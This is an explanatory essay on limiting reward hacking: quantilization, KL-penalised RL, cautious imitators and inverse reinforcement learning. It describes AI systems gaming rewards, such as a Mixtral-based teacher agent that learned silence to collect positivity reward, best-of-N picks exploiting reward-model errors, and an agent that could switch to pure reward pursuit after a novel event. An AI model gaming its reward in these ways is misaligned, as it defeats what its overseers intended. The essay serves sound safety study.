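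### What it would cost to use imitation alone

A developer who gave up RL would keep most of the breadth of current models, their speed, and some of the benefit of averaging out errors, but would mainly lose reliability, especially on long tasks. Developers can partly make up for this by sampling more answers. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiment, the base model solved 30% of the competition problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 19.3% for a single attempt by the RL model. The 16 attempts used only about eight times as much text as the RL model's single attempt, because the base model's answers were shorter. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, however, a model needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

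Developers could also recover the lost abilities by distilling the RL model into a student model. According to the survey, distillation can teach a student to solve problems it couldn't solve before. But somebody still has to train the teacher with RL, and the student would be imitating the RL model, so the safety argument for imitators of people wouldn't cover it.

Repeated sampling works for competition problems because each has a known answer to check the samples against. No automatic check could find which of 3,000 draft letters would best calm an angry customer, and a supervisor would not read them all.

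## Adding a reward to an imitator

A reward model could score all 3,000 draft letters in seconds and pick the best. But the highest-scoring letter might exploit an error in the reward model and be one that no clerk would send. This becomes more likely as the number of drafts grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same problem in robot control, where a program picks the highest-scoring of many proposed actions. Several proposals let a system seek a reward but limit how far it can depart from what people do.

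### Choosing at random from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed quantilization in 2015. A quantilizer ranks the actions a demonstrator might take by expected reward, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how likely the demonstrator was to take each. With q = 0.01, the letter program could write 1,000 drafts as an imitator and send one of the ten best at random. A quantilizer with q = 1 only imitates, but as q approaches 0 it becomes a search for the action with the highest expected reward that the demonstrator might conceivably take.

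Let D(a) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Discarding all but the best fraction and rescaling the rest multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm done by action a, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q, and nobody needs to know in advance which actions are harmful. Suppose a clerk has a one-in-a-million chance of sending a letter that exposes other customers' bank details, and a faulty reward scores that letter highest. A maximiser would send it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have at most a one-in-10,000 chance of sending it. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's results, quantilization is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

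The same factor limits the benefit. If a clerk would write a brilliant letter once in a billion attempts, q = 0.01 raises the chance to at most one in ten million. To make the brilliant letter likely, the company would need a q of about one in a billion, and the bound would then permit the harmful letter every time. Quantilization therefore works only where useful actions are much more common in human behaviour than harmful ones. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the choice of q as a knob. Turning it seems to improve performance, but the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. They also ask where a trusted distribution of actions would come from.

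To work out when quantilization's guarantee is worth having, Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divided an action's true value into the written reward and an unwritten part. The guarantee is best if the unwritten part can be very bad but not very good. If it can also be very good, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Rare successes that the written reward doesn't measure may offset the demonstrators' equally rare disasters, and selecting on that reward could discard the successes while keeping the disasters.

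Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated hopping figure earned points for leaning forward, and an RL agent learned to lean until it fell over. Carey built the quantilizers by behavioural cloning on only the highest-scoring demonstrations. They beat the RL agents in all three games. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer also hopped much better than the plain imitator, but in the other two games, a driving task and video pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the results don't follow the theory closely. Carey's quantilizers learned from a sample of demonstrations, so they could only approximate the ideal distribution.

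A more recent result supports the basic idea. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) studies how best to pick high-reward outputs while avoiding ones the original model would rarely produce. Under the paper's measure of deviation from the original model, the best method is to sample from that model and keep only outputs whose estimated reward exceeds a threshold, which is essentially a quantilizer.

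Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee, because the factors multiply. Two choices with q = 0.01 can make a harmful pair of actions 10,000 times as likely. Suppose a program buys or sells one share every minute, and a person would be equally likely to do either. No single choice can become more than twice as likely. But if another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and later runs the record as software, a million choices could encode a dangerous program. The letter program should therefore quantilize over whole letters rather than words, and ideally over everything it will ever write, though that is much harder to sample. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for long sequences of decisions, but it assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others, which is not true in the trading example.

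A quantilizer might also build a maximiser and leave the task to it. MIRI's summary argues that the limit covers this action too, so a quantilizer will rarely do it if the demonstrator rarely would. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds other systems. If the demonstrator is a programmer, they may write optimisers routinely, in which case the limit would not make this action rare.

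### Penalising distance from the imitator

Developers of language models more often use a penalty. They start RL from an imitator π₀, called the base policy, and look for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − b · KL(π‖π₀),

where the average is over the replies y that π writes and b is the weight of the penalty. The solution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

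J(π) = b log Z − b · KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does better. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the base policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check.

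RL can make an action almost certain even if the base policy takes it very rarely, though an action the base policy never takes stays impossible. Suppose the harmful letter again has a base probability of one in a million, b is 1, and the letter's reward is 20 points higher than that of every alternative. RL multiplies the letter's odds by exp(20), or about 485 million, which makes it about 485 times as likely as everything else put together. A fully optimised program would therefore send it 99.8% of the time, compared with at most 0.01% for the quantilizer.

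This happens because the penalty lets a reply's probability rise by any factor if its reward is high enough. Capping the reward restores a fixed limit. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, no reply can become more than exp(B/b) times as likely as before. With b = 1 and a cap of 4.6, the factor is about 100, as it was for the quantilizer. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested caps while using a reward to steer a model's choice of words. A tight cap prevented reward hacking even when the reward strongly influenced those choices.

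Another remedy is to make probability rise more slowly with reward. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) cites an argument that KL penalties can be too weak to prevent reward hacking reliably, and describes an alternative in which probability grows linearly with reward instead of exponentially. The robot study tried a softer choice among 75 candidate actions, in which each action's probability rose exponentially with its score. With the better settings, the robot completed tasks safely about 8 to 9 percentage points more often than without steering (43.8%). No setting was best on every measure, and the study calls the benefit modest.

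The penalty can also be too strong. An overconfident imitator gives almost no probability to anything but its most likely action, so the penalty for trying another action becomes very large. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found that this made training unstable and could stop a system from learning at all. Some training recipes for reasoning models leave the penalty out, including the one in *KDRL* (2025). Their models still begin as imitators, but the objective does not keep them close to that starting point.

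### Why an uncertain imitator leaves room for strange behaviour

In the example, the clerk really had a one-in-a-million chance of sending the harmful letter. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al.) examines a worse case, in which the person would never do the harmful thing but the imitator can't be sure of that.

Training makes KL(person‖imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖imitator) small, but keeping both small doesn't limit KL(policy‖person). Suppose a clerk would never promise a refund in gold, but the imitator gives this a probability of one in 1,000. A policy identical to the imitator has a penalty of zero, yet its KL divergence from the clerk is infinite. RL can then make the promise far more common if that increases the reward.

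A careful imitator has to leave such gaps, because it can't know how the clerk would act in situations that the archive doesn't cover. Cohen and colleagues analysed an ideal imitator ξ that uses the Solomonoff prior, which favours short programs. They proved the following. Let h be the history so far, U the measure of success that the RL agent maximises, and E an event that has just happened for the first time. For any level of expected success v below the maximum, some policy π does better than v and satisfies

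KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h))] / log 2.

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes the quantity in brackets, and d is a constant that covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. Once something simple and new has happened, an agent can switch to pursuing its reward almost perfectly while staying within a fixed distance of the imitator. The limit on this distance does not depend on how harmless the demonstrators were or how long the agent acts.

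To prove this, they take any program that might describe the clerk and add an instruction to behave like the clerk until E happens and then pursue the reward as effectively as possible. The two programs make identical predictions before E, so no record of the clerk's work up to then can distinguish them. If the added instruction takes 20 bits, the altered program keeps 1/2²⁰, about a millionth, of the original's weight. The imitator must therefore give the switch at least that much probability, which RL can increase.

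The first letter dated 2031 would be a simple, unprecedented event. A bigger archive leaves fewer of these events unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem applies to an agent that nobody can build, and it is alarming only if near-perfect pursuit of the reward is dangerous and the agent is capable enough to find such a strategy. The limit could also be loose. Code for a search procedure probably takes hundreds of bits or more, so a total allowance of 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) might prevent the switch. But developers usually set the penalty per token, and an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10,000 nats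 over a million tokens.

Cohen and colleagues then looked for a similar effect in a real language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. The model played a student in a written conversation and also served as the base policy for the teacher, an RL agent. The agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive a second program judged the reply to be. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. They had first tried a constant penalty per token, but either the agent ignored the penalty after finding a high-scoring strategy, or the penalty was too strong for the agent to learn anything.

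With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so the agent kept collecting reward while both stayed silent. It used most of its budget early in the conversation to start the silence. Continuing the silence used little more, because the base model predicts that an established pattern will continue. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could do only part of this. Making the conversation longer without raising the budget did not make the silences less frequent.

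When shown pairs of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make a kind of conversation typical even if the base model gives it a probability of only 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly responds to a student with silence in even 1 in 22,000 of the conversations in the training data. If they are right, the base model overestimates how often people do this, as the theory predicts. But they didn't count, and scraped web text may contain many broken transcripts. The agent also didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and its strategy was annoying rather than dangerous. The experiment is good evidence that a small KL budget can allow a large change in behaviour, but only weak evidence for the more catastrophic parts of the argument.

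The KL penalty may also be limiting the wrong thing by keeping the model's wording close to the imitator's. In a forum discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, one commenter suggested that the penalty mostly works sentence by sentence, so the text stays natural but the model can still write "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead to blatant reward hacking. The original post makes the related point that we would prefer to limit changes in outcomes rather than in actions.

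### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that asks the demonstrator to act when it is uncertain. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

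Suppose there are three possible replies to a letter and two plausible models of the clerk. One gives the replies probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the other gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The minimums are 0.7, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.8, so the program asks the clerk 20% of the time. It never sends the third reply on its own, because one plausible model gives that reply a probability of 0.

If the true model of the clerk is in the set, the program is never more likely to choose an action itself than the clerk would be. A model stays in the set as long as its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, which is 99% for w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001.

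The program also has to ask less and less often, or it would save the clerk no work. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and there are A possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all future steps is at most

A · (24/w + 12) / α³.

This limit is finite, so asking must eventually become rare. But with the numbers above and three actions, the limit is about 7 quadrillion, which would allow the program to ask at every step throughout any practical use. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether they can improve it. They suggest that starting with a period of ordinary demonstrations would often help by raising the true model's weight.

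The imitator did much better in simulation than the formula would suggest. It learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million models of the employee it was replacing. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 would have involved a request, it asked about 487 times on average. In 20 runs, no client noticed enough of a difference to leave.

The guarantee holds only if the models considered include the true model of the demonstrator, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is human. Someone also has to choose α without knowing w. The strongest results also assume that the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it, which is false if customers treat a letter differently once they learn that a machine wrote it. Computation is also a limit, because a computer can run half a million simple models but not every program that might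 plausibly describe a clerk. A few neural networks could stand in for all these programs, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because all the networks might miss the same possibility.

Cohen and colleagues propose using this cautious imitator as the base policy for RL. Its probabilities are never higher than the person's, so KL(policy‖cautious imitator) is at least as large as KL(policy‖person). A budget of 10 nats therefore keeps the policy within 10 nats of the person. The policy can't do anything the person would never do, and the system can ask for help if no permitted action is left. But the method can't remove the person's own rare mistakes. If the clerk has a one-in-a-million chance of sending the harmful letter, a budget of 10 nats still allows the program to send it about 76% of the time.

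### Whether goals carry over better than habits

Some critics object that all these methods tie a system to behaviour when it would be better to tie it to results. Someone might reasonably reward a machine for winning a chess game or curing malaria, even if no person would have thought of many of the steps it took. They argue that rewards extrapolate further to new situations than behaviour does, and that a method forbidding unusual steps stops working when people want something they can't do themselves.

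A defender can reply that extrapolating rewards is difficult too. If a new situation is similar enough to old ones for past rewards to be a guide, past behaviour may also be a guide. This seems right when a customer asks about a new product, but less so when the goal is a cure for malaria. Researchers would recognise a cure but have no idea how to produce one, so an imitator that asked them for the next step would get no useful answer. Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection. They say that staying close to human behaviour could limit superhuman intelligence, and they claim only a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

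The objection is strongest where the reward is reliable. A chess program can safely make moves that no person would consider, because the rules determine who won and the moves affect nothing outside the game. In a malaria programme, however, a reward based on recorded cases would encourage closing clinics, since fewer cases would then be recorded. A limit on unusual behaviour might prevent this.

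## Inferring what people want from what they do

A goal such as curing malaria can guide a machine in situations that past behaviour doesn't cover, but someone has to specify it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) avoids this by having the machine infer the goal from demonstrations.

Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as an example of a task that suits this approach. Drivers weigh speed against safety and comfort, but few could put numbers on the trade-off. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, say that learning a reward is often better than copying when a machine has to outperform people, work in new environments or be understandable. They add that a reward is usually a much shorter description of a task than a policy is. "Satisfy the customer within the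 refund rules" takes one line, while an archive of examples might be very large.

The inferred goal carries over to new situations only if the machine describes them in the same terms as the old ones. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) makes this point about rewards built from features, which are measurable properties of a situation. For example, a reward that depends on the length of a letter can't be used to decide how to handle a phone call.

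How accurate the inferred reward has to be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2022) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that engineers can use IRL just to imitate better, in which case a wrong reward does no harm if it produces the right behaviour. But a machine meant to outperform the people it learns from will act differently from them, so it matters whether the reward matches what they wanted.

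### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In its simplest form, the machine is given the demonstrator's policy π, the discount factor γ, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. The method assumes that π is the best possible policy and searches for a reward r(s) that would make it so.

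Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward that the demonstrator collects from situation s onwards. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition that r has to meet. For every situation s and every action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where both sums run over s′. The demonstrator's choice must lead to a future at least as good, on average, as any alternative would.

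A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because V is then zero and the two sides are equal, which makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but a person's real goal may not be the one with the widest margin. For example, a clerk may have been choosing between two replies that were almost equally good.

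Potential shaping produces many more reward functions that explain the same behavior. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the situation and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.99, and Φ is 1,000 while a customer's file is open and zero otherwise. Opening the file now adds 990 points, and closing it one step later subtracts 1,000. Discounted back to the moment of opening, that loss is also 990, so the two cancel and the clerk has no new reason to open files. In general, the discounted sum of the added terms along any path is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. The clerk's actions don't affect this sum, so the best policy stays the same.

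Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and shifts of reward among an action's possible outcomes that leave the action's average reward unchanged. A machine could optimize any of these rewards in the same environment and behave equally well. But the zero reward would be a harmful choice, because a machine that settled on it would have no reason to answer letters.

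### Maximum-entropy IRL

People rarely behave optimally for any simple reward, and a method that assumes they do can fail because of a single odd decision. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to learn the route preferences of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers from more than 100,000 miles of GPS records. Rather than assume optimal behavior, they assumed that people choose better options more often.

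1. Describe each route ζ by a list of features f(ζ), such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The taxi study used 22 features.
2. Assume that the reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features, θ · f(ζ), with unknown weights θ.
3. Look for a probability distribution over routes whose average features match those of the recorded routes. Many distributions do.
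4. Among these, choose the one with the greatest entropy, which means the one that adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match. It has the form P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Adjust θ until the recorded routes are as probable as possible. The slope to follow is the average features of the recorded routes minus the average features that the model predicts.

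Suppose two routes differ only in that one has an extra hard left turn, and drivers avoid that route 80% of the time. If the weight on hard left turns starts at zero, the model predicts an average of 0.5 extra turns per trip, while the records show an average of 0.2. The slope is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the weight falls until it reaches −1.39, where the model also predicts 0.2.

A network of more than 300,000 road segments has too many routes to list. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of the possible routes onward from each junction. It then works forwards from the start to calculate how often a driver who followed the model would use each road.

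Ziebart and colleagues trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver travelled. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the best of the other IRL methods gave 77.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the drivers' preferences at all, rather than from this particular method.

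If the driver's true reward is some weighted sum of the same features, matching those features also guarantees that the learner does exactly as well as the driver on average, even if it has the weights wrong. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens if the learner uses the inferred weights to find better routes.

The 2008 method treats chance events only approximately. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles them properly by letting each choice depend only on what the person has seen so far. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular formulation of IRL.

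Fitting a reward model to a supervisor's comparisons is much like maximum-entropy IRL with two options at a time. With only two possible routes, the formula in step 4 reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, with θ · f(ζ) as the reward. The developer knows both options in a comparison, but with demonstrations the machine has to consider everything the person could have done instead, and it can get this wrong. A clerk who never sends a replacement product may think replacements are a bad idea, or her computer may not offer that option. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work in which such mistakes about the available choices were sometimes catastrophic.

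### One set of choices, several models of error

Suppose a clerk often has to choose between replies A and B, and picks A 80% of the time. Suppose also that the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(k × reward), where k measures how reliably she picks the better option. Her odds are 4 to 1, so

k × (reward of A − reward of B) = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

If k is 1, A is better by 1.39 points. If k is 2, A is better by only 0.69 points, because a more reliable clerk would choose A just as often with a smaller difference. If k is −1, A is worse by 1.39 points, and the clerk usually picks the option she likes less. All three explanations predict her choices equally well.

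The choice between k = 1 and k = 2 often doesn't matter, since it only rescales the reward without changing the ranking. But if the clerk is careful with large refunds and careless with small ones, a machine that assumes one value of k for both would misjudge how much she cares about each. The scale also matters when developers combine the reward with a KL penalty, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

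A negative k would be an absurd description of everything a person does, but not of particular habits. If the clerk puts off difficult letters on 80% of mornings, she may prefer it that way, or she may regret it every afternoon.

Even two reasonable models of noisy choice can imply different preferences from the same behavior. Ziebart and colleagues describe a driver with three equally good routes, two of which start along the same road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A rival model, which applies the exponential formula at each junction, gives each of the two starting roads 50%, so the route with its own starting road gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Suppose real drivers use each route a third of the time. They would then take the first of those starting roads half as often as the shared one, and fitting the rival model to their choices would rate the route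 along it worse by log 2, or 0.69 points.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann generalised the problem by modelling a person as a reward R and a planner p. The planner, which includes all the person's biases and limitations, turns the reward into behaviour π, so p(R) = π. They asked whether a machine could work out R if it were given the exact π for every situation the person could face.

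Behavior alone can't reveal what a person wants, because for any policy π and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into π. One such planner produces π regardless of the reward. An earlier theorem, applied to this case, shows that whatever a machine does without knowing the reward, there is a possible reward under which its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

The obvious remedy is Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and described three degenerate explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

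- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs π whatever the reward is.
- The person gets one point for each action that π prescribes and zero for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person loses one point for each action that π prescribes, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A machine that pursued the inferred reward would behave very differently in these three cases. If people want nothing, it has no reason to do anything. If they want to take exactly the actions they take, it imitates them. If they dislike every action they take, it does anything except what a person would do.

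The argument that simplicity favours these explanations has three steps. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy and takes very little code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. A few lines of code can build each degenerate explanation from the policy, so all three are close to that minimum length. The true explanation probably isn't, because it has to specify exactly how biased the person is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed their offers, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such details for hundreds of biases.

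They present that last step as a conjecture, and a critic could reject it. Perhaps the shortest program that behaves like a person has to contain the person's real goals and biases anyway, so the true explanation adds almost no length. Even then, simplicity would not identify the true explanation. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does a planner that treats every reward as its opposite, combined with −R. The two explanations are about equally long, since minimising the reverse of a goal takes no more code than maximising the goal. A machine that chose −R would work against everything the person wanted.

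Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't remove the problem. Neither does requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex, since someone could meet that requirement by using one degenerate explanation for half of all situations and another for the rest.

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that a machine needs some too, because it can't derive them from observation. Their theorem shows that no amount of data or computing power would make these assumptions unnecessary, but it doesn't rule out IRL that has them built in.

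### Why the model of mistakes matters so much

Christiano reached a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thought this problem was wide open.

His explanation is that predictive accuracy, the usual standard for machine learning, doesn't help here. A perfectly accurate model of a clerk only lets a machine write the letters she would write. To improve on her, the machine has to separate her mistakes from her preferences. The model of her errors makes that division, so it determines everything the machine does differently from her. But two models that divide her behaviour differently can make identical predictions, and then testing their accuracy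 can't distinguish them.

Christiano was optimistic about narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doubted the approach would work for designing a city or running a company. He thought it was no easier to write down how people fall short of rationality than to write down a complete model of human behaviour. He also worried that progress in cognitive science might show that the question had no well-defined answer.

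The taxi results are consistent with this. The drivers' aims were limited, Ziebart and colleagues could list the relevant features, and a mistaken weight would delay a passenger by a minute or two.

### How small errors in the model affect the inferred reward

A slightly wrong model of human choice might be good enough, as slightly wrong models are in most of engineering. Skalse and Abate tested this mathematically by asking how far the inferred reward could be from the true one if the assumed model was slightly off. Their measure of distance between rewards is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated.

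An error in k is harmless on this measure as long as the assumed and true values are both positive. The other errors examined can be very harmful.

If choice probabilities change continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in observed behaviour can reverse the inferred reward almost completely. Suppose a clerk picks A over B 50.1% of the time, but only 49.9% of the time in our records. We would then infer that she prefers B, and a machine that maximises the inferred reward would choose B every time. This may not matter if she hardly cares, but she may care a great deal and choose carelessly, and we can't tell which from her behaviour.

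**Discounting.** An IRL method usually has to assume how much people discount the future, and published estimates vary widely. The reward described earlier gives 990 points for opening a customer's file and takes away 1,000 for closing it a step later. At a discount factor of 0.99, this reward has no effect on behaviour, so a machine that assumes 0.99 can't rule it out. But at 0.98, the later penalty counts as 980 points, so opening and closing a file earns 10 points each time. Skalse and Abate proved that for any error in the discount factor, however small, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

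The same limit applies if the machine is slightly wrong about the consequences of actions. Suppose a reward adds 1,000 points when a parcel arrives on time and subtracts 1,000 when it is late. If half of parcels arrive on time, the average is zero points per parcel, so there is no reason to send them. If 51% arrive on time, the average is 20 points, so there is.

These are worst cases, and the last two examples rely on enormous rewards that almost cancel out. It is implausible, for instance, that clerks value opening files at 990 points. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such rewards might avoid some of their results, but point out that somebody would have to make sure the true reward wasn't ruled out too. They conclude that people should use IRL cautiously and examine the rewards it produces. The theorems show that any assurance that IRL will work with a slightly wrong model has to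 come from assumptions about which goals are plausible, much as Armstrong and Mindermann argued about planners. They don't show that IRL usually fails with such a model.

### Ways to narrow down the possibilities

One response is to watch people in more than one environment. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Amin and Singh (2016) concluded that observing the best behaviour in a sufficiently rich class of environments removes the ambiguity that comes from having seen only one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) also studied when a reward is identifiable. Variety helps in the parcel example because, if the company switches to a more reliable courier, a clerk who really values punctual parcels will send more of them, while one who doesn't care will carry on as before.

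Amin, Jiang and Singh turned this into a continuing process, which they called repeated inverse reinforcement learning. The machine performs a series of tasks for a person, who demonstrates the right behaviour whenever it surprises them by acting worse than they would have. The aim is to have as few surprises as possible.

Observing a person in varied environments removes ambiguity about their reward only if the machine already has a correct model of how the person turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even a machine given the person's behaviour in every possible situation could not distinguish a rational person from an anti-rational one with the opposite goals.

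Another response is to learn people's biases from data, as Shah and others did in 2019. Armstrong and Mindermann describe early work of this kind that made two assumptions. The first is that people are close to noisily rational, so the machine starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. They called this a promising first try. The second is that the machine can learn the planner from tasks where the reward is already known. For example, the company could have its clerks play a game for cash prizes, measure their mistakes, and assume they make the same mistakes with letters.

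Both assumptions help to distinguish a rational planner from an anti-rational one, which Occam's razor could not do. Starting near rationality makes learning unlikely to end at the anti-rational planner, and a known reward settles the sign of k. But the cash game is useful only if biases carry over from one task to another, and the difference between chocolate and wine suggests that they may not do so exactly. The clerks may also want things other than the cash, such as to impress a colleague.

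Researchers can instead state their assumptions about human reasoning explicitly. Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models people as planners who think a little way ahead, act, and then think again. This lets a machine infer a goal from a failed attempt. If a woman walks up to a locked door and turns back, a machine that assumes perfect planning would have to infer that she only wanted to walk to the door. A machine that assumes limited planning can infer that she wanted something behind it, and could fetch the key. But people have many biases, each of which needs its own description, and a machine will mistake any bias the researchers leave out for a preference.

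Evidence about how people think could help show what they want when their behaviour fits more than one goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and matches a confident bet from Bob. She might want his money and have calculated that her cards will probably win, or she might want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. Her action fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites. Anyone who could see which calculation she made would know her goal. But with a real person, they would first need to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's confidence, and this requires further assumptions.

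### Language models as a source of assumptions

Language models may be an easy source of normative assumptions. They learn from a large amount of text in which people explain their goals, apologise for their mistakes and complain about other people's. If the company asked a current model why clerks write shorter replies late in the afternoon, the model would probably suggest tiredness before a preference for short replies.

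Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies here, because writing is also behaviour, and taking an apology as evidence of a mistake is an assumption. But it is a sensible assumption, and the model learns it from people instead of from a programmer's list. The main limit is that people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which individuals changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. A language model's answer will reflect some mixture of these views, along with whatever its developers rewarded in later training. A customer may also want something that hardly anybody has written about.

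In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the inferred reward as computer code. An evolutionary search used the model to propose and improve programs that would explain an expert's recorded behaviour. They tested the method on simulated bodies, simple instruction-following tasks and Android phone use. They report that it learned highly accurate rewards efficiently and produced strong policies compared with imitation learning and with RL on the true reward.

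Readable code makes it much easier to examine an inferred reward, as Skalse and Abate recommend. A person could spot a line that awards 990 points for opening a file and delete it. The language model may also be unlikely to write such a line, since it was trained on many programs that express ordinary goals. But *GRACE* used tasks with known objectives, where the researchers could check the answer, so it doesn't show that a language model can separate a person's values from their mistakes when nobody knows the right answer.

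### Applying IRL to language models

IRL can also help train language models. It is useful here because experts have written good answers to many questions that no automatic check can score. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning on those answers, but Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this can be fragile once the model departs from the situations in the demonstrations. A bad opening sentence can cause this, because the model has to continue from what it has already written.

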